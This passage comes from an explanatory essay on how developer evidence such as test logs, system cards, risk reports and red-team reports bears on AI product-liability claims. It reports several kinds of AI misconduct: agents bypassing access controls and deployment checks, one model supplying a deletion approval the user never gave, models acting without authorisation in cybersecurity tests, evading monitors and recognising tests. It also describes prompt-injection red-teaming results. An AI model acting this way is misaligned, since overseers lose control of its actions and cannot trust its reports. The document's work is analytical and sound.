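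Replaying real tasks comes closer to those conditions. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra produce that turn, while another model simulated its tools' replies. An automated monitor flagged Astra 34 times for severe misbehaviour (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, Astra had changed a script that blocked unreviewed software from going live. In another, it had bypassed an application's access controls by writing directly to the database. The simulated workplace tests had found no such circumvention. However, evaluation awareness appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions.

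### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

A test item loses its value if the model has already seen the answer, a problem called contamination. It usually happens when test items end up in the training data, but models with internet access can also find answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, had leaked into papers, blog posts and software forums. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 also identified the test and decrypted the answers. OpenAI suggests developers can treat runs in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated ones.

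A developer can avoid contamination by writing the test after training, as OpenAI did for Astra's tests with blocked commands and "access denied" errors. This works only for that model, because the next model may train on published descriptions of the test.

Automated scorers also make mistakes. If a scorer misses half of all deletions, 2,000 runs without a flag give an upper bound of 0.3% on the deletion rate instead of 0.15%. In the archive case, a program can check for the folder, which is much safer than having a second model read the agent's report. When peralice reviewed runs that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest enough that the grader at first seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that they misstated the numbers in the model's own code. Graders can also favour related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 marked transcripts slightly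 more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

Tests can also be run with the wrong settings. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, found that its runs labelled "without thinking" had used the model's reasoning mode because a default had changed. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test nearly three weeks after publication because of a misconfiguration. Such errors can occur without anyone being dishonest, and an outsider can find them only if the log records the settings actually used, not just the ones the engineers intended.

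### Weak tests and the wrong version

Under-elicitation means that a test does not push a system hard enough to bring out what it can do. For example, an agent limited to ten steps could run out before it finds the maintenance program. Gray Swan's tests of Fable 5.1 show how large the effect can be. Its automated attacker hid malicious instructions in 40 coding scenarios and succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. A stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% on the same scenarios. The stronger attacker had trained on those scenarios and had 200 tries at each, so its success rate does not predict how often real attackers would succeed. But the first result made the system look more resistant than it was.

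The same test shows that results can depend on whether the developer tested the new model alone or the combined system. When Fable 5.1's safety filters detect a sensitive cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. All the stronger attacker's successes came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A developer could truthfully report that no attack on the new model had succeeded, although more than half of the attacks on the combined system had. The second result is the relevant one in a product liability case because the customer buys the combined system.

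Logs can obscure a switch from one model to another. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when Opus 4.8 replaced the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included refusals and the older model's answers.

The model may also change between the test and the sale. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on an early version, with observations dating from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Most of the behaviour tests in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 concern the model in various test set-ups, not the apps that customers use. Additional instructions can make a product safer than the bare model. In OpenAI's workplace tests, a policy on when the model should ask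 for confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%.

### How to shape results without falsifying them

A developer can make its evidence look better by choosing what to count. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, the rate of severe flags was 0.063%, but lesser flags, for conduct such as overstating success, appeared in 13.62% of tasks. Both figures are correct, and a lawyer would cite the one that helped their case. A developer can also choose which test settings to report. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in the decoy test, while the system card gives 55.4% for maximum reasoning. In this case, the lower figure made the new model's improvement look smaller.

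If a developer does not set the threshold for a safety test in advance, it can easily choose one that fits the score, and a pass is then weak evidence in court. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises Anthropic for not making clear what score on its biological risk tests would have put the model in a higher risk category.

Repeating a test until it comes out well is harder to detect. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, and the developer tests it in five batches of 2,000 runs. Each batch has about a 13.5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one batch is clean is 1 − (1 − 0.135)⁵, or about 52%. If the developer shows only a clean batch and calls the others trials of the test software, the court's belief in a defect should fall from 70% to about 55%, not to the 24% that would be justified if the developer had run only one batch.

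Leaving results out can also be legitimate. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, because the model showed clear signs of recognising them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic disclosed this, and the results might have been misleading. But another developer could give the same reason for omitting a test its model had failed, so the claimant's expert should still receive the omitted runs.

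### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy for selective reporting is to register the test plan in advance. Before the first run, the developer records the tasks, the system version, the number of runs, the scorer, the grounds for exclusion and the result that would count as a failure. It then lodges a cryptographic hash of the plan with an outside time-stamping service. This takes a few hours and means the developer cannot quietly abandon a test that goes badly. However, registration does not make a weak test stronger, and a plan written before release will rarely cover the accident that later leads to a claim.

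A complete list of test runs prevents the developer from presenting only the best batch. Automatic logging and storage are cheap. The main burdens on the developer are that its engineers must spend time explaining thousands of abandoned trials, its trade secrets may be exposed, and a full record of failures helps the claimant.

The law could encourage both registered test plans and full lists of test runs. Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* (2026), which would presume that a tested system was not defective, does not expressly require either. It refers to testing "consistent with industry best practices", so if ordinary industry practice includes neither, reporting only the best results could satisfy that condition.

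Outside testing can reveal problems that a developer's own staff missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses 43 runs in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In nine of them, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught recent incidents of this kind and its internal tests did not. The realism of the institute's test made it both revealing and harmful, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default.

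Evaluators described as "independent" may have had very limited access. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, and had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it redacted nothing. A court should still ask what tests the outside evaluators could run, how long they had and who could change their report.

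Records of real sessions show how a system behaves outside artificial test conditions. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied an approval the user had never written. At a rate just under 0.01%, 4 million completions would include almost 400 such events.

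In the archive case, suppose the developer had monitored all 4 million sessions with a refused deletion and found only the family's loss. The 95% upper bound would then be about 1.2 failures per million sessions, more than a thousand times lower than the bound from 2,000 clean tests. This would be the developer's best evidence that the failure was rare. But to get it, the company would have needed to monitor millions of people's private computers with a system that reliably recognises a wrongful deletion. The records would also identify any other customers who had lost files this way, and the family could call them as witnesses.

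## System cards and risk reports

Leading developers publish a system card with each major model, summarizing its abilities, safety tests, known risks and safeguards. Some also publish risk reports covering all of their models over several months, in which they argue that the danger from those models is acceptable. In the archive case, the developer would offer its system card to show that it had thought about deleted files before it sold the agent, and the family's lawyers would search the card for admissions.

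### What the documents contain

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra opens with seven conclusions about safety, then reports results on harmful requests, protecting teenagers, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Anthropic's card from the same week covers one model that the company releases in two forms, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A court would need to know which form the customer used.

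Cards also leave a lot out. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured more like a legal brief. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. The report also lists the argument's limitations and includes a review of the assessment by Anthropic's model Claude. That review would add little in court because Claude is the product under assessment.

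System cards and risk reports mix measured facts, judgements and intentions, often on the same page. A court should separate the three, as in these examples from the Astra card.

| Statement | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra resisted hidden instructions 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% | Measured fact | Read the evaluation log |
| Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | Judgement | Ask which tests support it and which results pointed the other way |
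| OpenAI will keep investigating whether Astra can evade its monitors | Intention | Ask what the company did afterwards |

Measurements have the most probative value, but only for the conditions of the test. OpenAI tested Astra's handling of difficult conversations without the product's outer safeguards, and chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates do not describe ordinary use. Its figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones first released. A lawyer who finds different figures in the older models' own cards could mistake a change in the model or the test for an error.

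A developer can much more easily slant its judgements, because words such as "low" and "better aligned" have no agreed threshold. Its statements about what it intends to do prove almost nothing about the product that caused the harm. A promise to add a safeguard even suggests that the product lacked it.

### What a card can prove for the developer

A system card can prove that, by a certain date, the developer had considered a risk, tested for it and disclosed the result. As with a pre-release test log, the early date shows that nobody tailored the card to the claim, but the developer may still have reported results selectively.

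The date is useful only if the court has the right version. OpenAI logged six sets of changes to the Astra card in its first 26 days. Six days after release, it expanded the card's discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests and removed a chart to reduce confusion. A developer that relies on a caveat should be able to show that the caveat was in the card when the customer started using the product.

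Even a thorough system card will seldom rebut a presumption of defect under the Directive, because liability there does not depend on fault. If two companies sell identical agents and only one publishes a 200-page card, the agents are still equally safe. The card is useful mainly as a summary of the test results, and the underlying logs would be better evidence. A prominent warning might reduce the compensation if the customer carelessly ignored it, since Article 13 allows for the injured person's own fault, but few people read a system card before asking an agent to tidy a disk.

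A risk report helps even less in a case like this, because it covers catastrophic risks. Evidence that an agent is very unlikely to help build a biological weapon doesn't show that it is unlikely to delete family photographs.

System cards matter more in the United States. A negligence claim depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, and a card can show that the developer looked for the hazard and measured it before release. Many states judge design defects similarly, weighing the foreseeable risks against a reasonable alternative design. A card may also help a developer defend against punitive damages, which made up $200 million of the award in *Benavides*, because a company that tested for a risk and published the result is harder to accuse of consciously disregarding it.

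In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A sentence deep in a technical document will rarely be an adequate warning to a consumer, but it may well be adequate for a company that builds products on someone else's model and has engineers to read the system card. If the archive agent ran on another developer's model, and the model's card had warned that it looks for ways around refused permissions, the developer could argue that the agent's maker should have blocked those workarounds.

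### How a card can harm its author

Disclosing a hazard proves that the developer knew about it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company says it had described both problems in earlier system cards. In a negligence case, those system cards would be strong evidence that Anthropic could have foreseen the incidents.

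Anthropic had also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test environment. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked this letter back. A plaintiff would present the letter alongside the later account.

Knowledge matters less under the Directive, but a disclosed hazard could still help a claimant show a likely defect under Article 10(4).

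An admission can also weaken the developer's other evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when told to carry out sabotage. These findings come mostly from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. A claimant could still quote them if the company offered a harmless-looking reasoning log or a clean monitoring record as evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

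A developer's description of a safeguard may lead people to expect that it is working when it is not. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced them, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on its security findings, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk.

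Contractors are not ordinary customers, so the gap does not prove that the public product was defective. A similar gap in a consumer product would be far more damaging. If the card in the archive case had promised that the agent always asks before deleting anything permanently, the family could cite that promise as evidence of the safety the public was entitled to expect. In the United States, they might also argue that it was an express warranty, a promise about the product that the seller must keep.

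A correction shows that an earlier statement was wrong or incomplete, but it may also show that the developer kept checking. Anthropic first reported three incidents of unauthorised access after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. The company found these transcripts, and a fourth incident in them, while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

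The correction makes Anthropic's first count less credible and its second more credible. Some changes to a card reflect changes to the product rather than corrections. Two days after publishing the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced its description of one safeguard because the safeguard now worked differently. A court hearing a claim about those two days would need the old text.

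### METR's review of October 2026

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In a review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed whether "low" was right for the models that existed in July. They read the internal version of the report, including material Anthropic withheld from the public, but they ran no tests and called their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators much greater access.

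Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the withheld material also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

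An outside reviewer's reasons for agreeing with the developer would be of little use to the defence, though a lawyer could truthfully tell a court that the reviewer had agreed. A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe may still be able to delete a folder, and the next model may have greater abilities. The effect of the withheld examples is a good reason to give the claimant's expert the internal version of any report the developer relies on.

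Anthropic had conceded part of the criticism in advance, listing among the report's limitations that its models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. It also gave METR far more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

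METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so their greater access did not mean that the public saw more. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the public version of a report can leave out. Anthropic's public report described the boost that AI gave to its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described exceeding two overall as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

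*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot be one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no powers that Anthropic cannot revoke. However, METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR's ties to AI companies are a better reason to doubt its reassurance than its criticism, since a reviewer friendly to the company would have little reason to exaggerate the report's faults.

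### Penalties for false statements and omissions

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's candid disclosures, including one about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. But readers still have to assume that Anthropic did not leave out something worse. Several laws now penalise false statements in such documents, but they differ in how far they cover omissions.

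California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban covers some omissions, because a true statement can mislead by leaving something out. Omitting required information is a separate violation. The developer may redact trade secrets, but it must keep the full text for five years and describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets. A claimant could use that description to ask a court for the missing passages.

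SB 53 would not help the family in the archive case, because a false claim that an agent never deletes private files falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That definition covers only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 expressly prohibited knowing and materially misleading omissions. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, which mentions only statements, so the Act may cover omissions less clearly than the original bill did.

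The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers more of a developer's internal records. The code is voluntary and helps model providers show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must document each model, protect the documentation from unintended changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. For the most capable models, they must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and these are harder to skew than examples the developer picks.

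Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The word "incomplete" clearly covers omissions. The AI Office keeps these documents confidential, but a claimant can ask a court to order the developer to disclose its own copies under Article 9 of the Directive.

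Only people who bought or sold a company's securities can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in American securities law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. The law is stricter about registration statements, which companies file to offer shares to the public. Investors can sue if a registration statement omits a material fact that the law requires it to include. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has filed one.

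Securities law can also make a company liable for a statement of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. A company could face a claim on this ground if its registration statement called its risk "low" but left out serious doubts about its own monitoring.

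For an ordinary consumer product, general consumer law may be the most useful check. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from omitting material information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. It applies to both tidying agents and frontier models. If the developer in the archive case advertised its clean test runs but left out the runs in which the agent deleted protected folders, the family could rely on the directive without showing a risk of catastrophe.

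## Red-team reports

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Ordinary safety tests repeat tasks written in advance, but a red team adapts each attempt to the last, so it can find failures that the engineers never imagined. System cards usually describe red-teaming in a few paragraphs, and companies tend to keep the full reports private. A developer might use such a report to argue that its testers looked for a failure and did not find it, that they found it and the engineers fixed it, or that it appears only under extreme misuse.

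### How an exercise is set up

In the archive case, the developer might hire five security specialists for two weeks, give them the finished agent on virtual computers, and ask them to make it destroy files the user wanted to keep. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods, which varied widely. Some gave testers thirty minutes and others two weeks. Some testers were members of the public and others were licensed professionals. Some had only a chat window, while others had a working agent. Some organisers asked for any harmful behaviour, others for a single risk, and some never defined what counted as a failure.

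The choice of access, goals and definition of failure limits what a red team can find. Testers with only a chat window cannot see whether the system deletes a folder. Testers checking whether the system will help with weapons may not report a deleted folder even if they notice it. If the organisers define a failure as harmful text, a deletion does not count.

The wording of the instructions also affects the results. Feffer and colleagues had an AI attacker follow 45 versions of the instructions from five real exercises, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of it. With only five original sets of instructions, the effect of any one feature is hard to isolate. Still, a developer could lower its failure count by rewording the instructions without changing the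 product. This is one reason to distrust comparisons between exercises. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) concludes that attack success rates from different systems seldom meet the conditions for a valid comparison.

Developers often leave these details out of their reports, and some mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, made a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models. Only one result included the exact numbers of both failures and trials. The family's expert should ask for both numbers, along with the hours worked, the actions the organisers ruled out and the lines of attack the team abandoned.

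### When the testers found nothing

A red-team report that found no failure is weak evidence against a defect unless the team would probably have found the failure in question. Suppose a team would report a failure in 90% of defective agents and in 10% of sound ones, because it sometimes counts a harmless slip as a failure. If it finds nothing, the odds of a defect fall to a ninth of what they were, so a court that was 70% sure of the defect should now be about 21% sure. If the team would instead report a failure in 85% of sound agents, finding nothing should lower the court's confidence only to about 61%. Both figures hold only if the developer hides nothing.

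Developers can measure the 90% figure by giving the team an agent with a known failure and seeing whether the team finds it. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the results. She also warns against counting attempts as separate tests. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. A report that lists 10,000 attempts may therefore describe only five or six independent trials.

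A red-team report that finds no failures can be good evidence about common failures. Kaur calculates that if a risky system fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts without a failure carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. For failures rarer than about one in 750 prompts, a single failure carries more evidence than a clean run, and much emergent behaviour is likely to be that rare.

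A red-team report that found no problems cannot disprove an obvious malfunction recorded in the incident log. It is more useful when the log is missing and the family relies on Article 10(4). It can help rebut a presumption based on a breached safety rule only if the team attacked the feature that the rule concerns. Withholding the report could raise a presumption of defectiveness, unless the report is privileged.

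### Estimating what the testers missed

Two teams that work separately can show how much both of them missed. Suppose one team finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 failures are 30% of the total, so the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found. Ecologists use this method to count animals, and software inspectors have long used it to estimate remaining bugs. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version that corrects for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the two teams' counts and m is the overlap. Here it gives an estimated total of 97, with a 95% interval from roughly 65 to 129.

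The estimate depends on the teams working independently. In the table, the true total is always 100 and only the overlap changes.

| How the teams worked | Failures in common | Estimated total | Found | Estimated missed | Really missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 | 42 |
| From the same list of attacks | 24 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 54 |
| On different parts of the product | 3 | 400 | 67 | 333 | 33 |

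Teams that think alike tend to find the same failures, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate of how many failures remain undiscovered. The overlap also grows when some failures are easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones. A developer could therefore make its testing look almost complete by hiring two teams with the same training and tools, or by counting similar failures as identical.

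Two teams that rely on the same AI model may miss the same flaws. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed code for security flaws. It found every flaw of some types and none of four other types, judged against a list from Snyk's own tool. If both teams used that model, they could agree closely about the types it detects while both missing the other four.

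The estimate can be wrong without any sign of it in the result. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the method to actions missing from AI agents' logs. In one set of simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that were also invisible in the system's final state. The 95% interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. A court should therefore ask who was on each team and what they shared before it relies on the total. The court cannot tell from even a sound estimate whether the failure that destroyed the family's photographs was among the 42.

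### From the exercise to ordinary use

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest on the platform of Gray Swan, a security-testing company. Its 464 participants tried to make AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails, web pages and files. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, without knowing which model they faced. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or about 3%, and every model failed some of the time.

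Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so more effort would probably have produced more successes, though many of them may have exploited the same weakness. A developer that stopped such an exercise early could truthfully report far fewer successes. The participants saw more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually could, so the 3% should not be read as a failure rate for customers.

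Red-team results are also a poor guide to how often a model will fail after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict whether particular kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT would become more or less common with a new model. Predictions based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Predictions based on replaying real conversations from an earlier release with the new model were right 92% of the time. Both figures cover only misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold.

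The prompts were a fixed set of past failures, not a live red team, and the comparison covered only forbidden content, such as sexual material. OpenAI's researchers were also assessing their own method, which had failures. One misbehaviour was 21 times as common as they had predicted. Even so, a developer should not present a low success rate in red-teaming as evidence that customers will rarely see the failure.

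Real users also do things that testers do not think of, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that this can expose failures that developers did not anticipate. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how to look for failures that emerge only in rare situations. In the archive case, a team might have spent two weeks trying to trick the agent without ever giving it a full disk and a locked folder.

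### Failures found and fixed, or left alone

If a tester records the agent working around a refusal, and a colleague can reproduce it, the agent is capable of it, even if many other testers never see it happen. A developer that says it fixed the failure must show that the customer's version contained the fix and that the fix works beyond the reported case. Engineers can train a model to behave well on the exact wording a tester used while leaving the underlying tendency intact. Kaur therefore recommends reporting results on kinds of attack that the developer held back from training. The original testers should also get time to try to break the fix.

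A fix that survives such a retest is good evidence against the claim that a defect is likely under Article 10(4). If the failure breached a safety rule but was repaired before sale, the customer's product no longer breaches that rule, and the presumption in Article 10(2)(b) does not arise. But if the agent later repeats the failure with a customer, the report suggests that the fix did not work.

A red-team report showing that the developer found the failure and left it unfixed would be the most useful document the family could obtain. The developer's own testers wrote it before anyone had a reason to sue, and it describes the behaviour that destroyed the photographs. It would probably be enough to show a likely defect under Article 10(4), and it might prove the defect outright. It would also make it very hard for the developer to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. In the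 United States, a plaintiff would use it to seek punitive damages.

Developers cannot fix every failure a red team finds, and some are trivial. A developer that leaves one unfixed should record its reasons at the time, including how serious it thought the failure was and which other safeguards would contain it. Such a record is more convincing when the failure is a misfiled document than when it is a permanent deletion. Testing less to avoid creating damaging documents is a poor strategy under the Directive, because a company is liable for a defect whether or not it knew about it.

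### Foreseeable misuse

A developer may concede that its agent fails but argue that it does so only under extreme misuse. Under Article 7(2)(b), a court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable use. This includes some misuse, but recital 31 limits it to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". For obvious malfunctions, recital 46 also includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour".

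The effort recorded in a red-team report can help a court decide whether misuse was foreseeable. Suppose the red team in the archive case got the agent to work around refusals only by typing "do whatever it takes". That instruction is careless, but it is easy to predict from a customer who has just seen a third error message. The developer would have a much better argument that the misuse was unforeseeable if two specialists had needed a week of elaborate deception. The report can also hurt the developer, because if untrained testers can produce a failure in half an hour, customers will produce it too.

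Some testers measure the effort in money. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of making four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two models resisted and the other two failed for under $300 each. A cost that low makes it hard to call the misuse extreme in a technical sense, but anyone planning such an attack is acting unlawfully.

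If extreme misuse caused the harm, the claimant will find it harder to show a malfunction during foreseeable use under Article 10(2)(c), or that a defect is likely under Article 10(4). Misuse does not rebut a presumption that arose because the developer withheld evidence. The misuse argument also fails against a customer who only opened a web page in which a criminal had hidden instructions, because the customer was using the agent normally. Under Article 13(1) of the Directive, a third party's act does not reduce the developer's liability if the product was also defective. In the archive case, the family asked a tidying agent to tidy a disk, which is the use the developer advertised.

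### Who pays, who sees and who may publish

A contractor that hopes for more work has a reason to please the developer, while a contestant earns money only by finding failures. The Gray Swan contest paid $40,000 in prizes, and Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that its successor offers $300,000. But AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored the earlier contest, and company employees helped write the paper. Each company received the attacks on its own models, while the British and American government institutes received all the attacks. A claimant could ask a court under Article 9 to order the company to disclose the attacks it received.

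Developers also invite outsiders into their own red-team programmes. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities and regional experts. These outsiders may think of attacks that Microsoft's staff would not, but a court should still ask who chose the scope of the tests and whether the outsiders could publish their findings without permission. Inside a company, the red team should not report to the managers whose product it tests. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists owning a risk and providing assurance about it as separate responsibilities under the code.

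Government institutes depend on developers for access to models before release, though not for money. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. By 11 October, the US had reportedly reversed course (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

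The institute's tests can produce findings that developers would rather not see. In its cybersecurity exercises, for example, models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that these actions involved both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The value of a clean result from the institute, or any other outside evaluator, is limited by the evaluator's access to the version the customer used.

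### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers who test a product without the developer's permission and report a failure may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, because terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Critics can fairly object that attackers would pose as researchers. The proposal tries to limit this by protecting only people who follow the rules and by letting independent reviewers help decide who qualifies.

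American law protects such testers only partly. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking statute, but companies can still sue. The policy also fits poorly with research into whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on circumventing technical protections.

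Protecting researchers from lawsuits is of limited use to a claimant if the researchers must keep their findings secret. A better rule would let them publish after the developer has had a fixed time to respond. The date of the private report to the developer would then show when it learned of the failure. Where researchers lack such protection, a developer that bans outside testing can hardly argue that its agent must be safe because no outsider has reported a problem.

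## Interpretability findings

A red-team report can show that an agent works around refused permissions, but not why. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In the archive case, the developer might use their findings to argue that something peculiar to that session caused the deletion, or that the agent never planned to deceive the customer. Such findings can support or rule out a specific explanation of an incident, but they cannot yet show that a model has no flaws.

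### What an explanation could do for the defence

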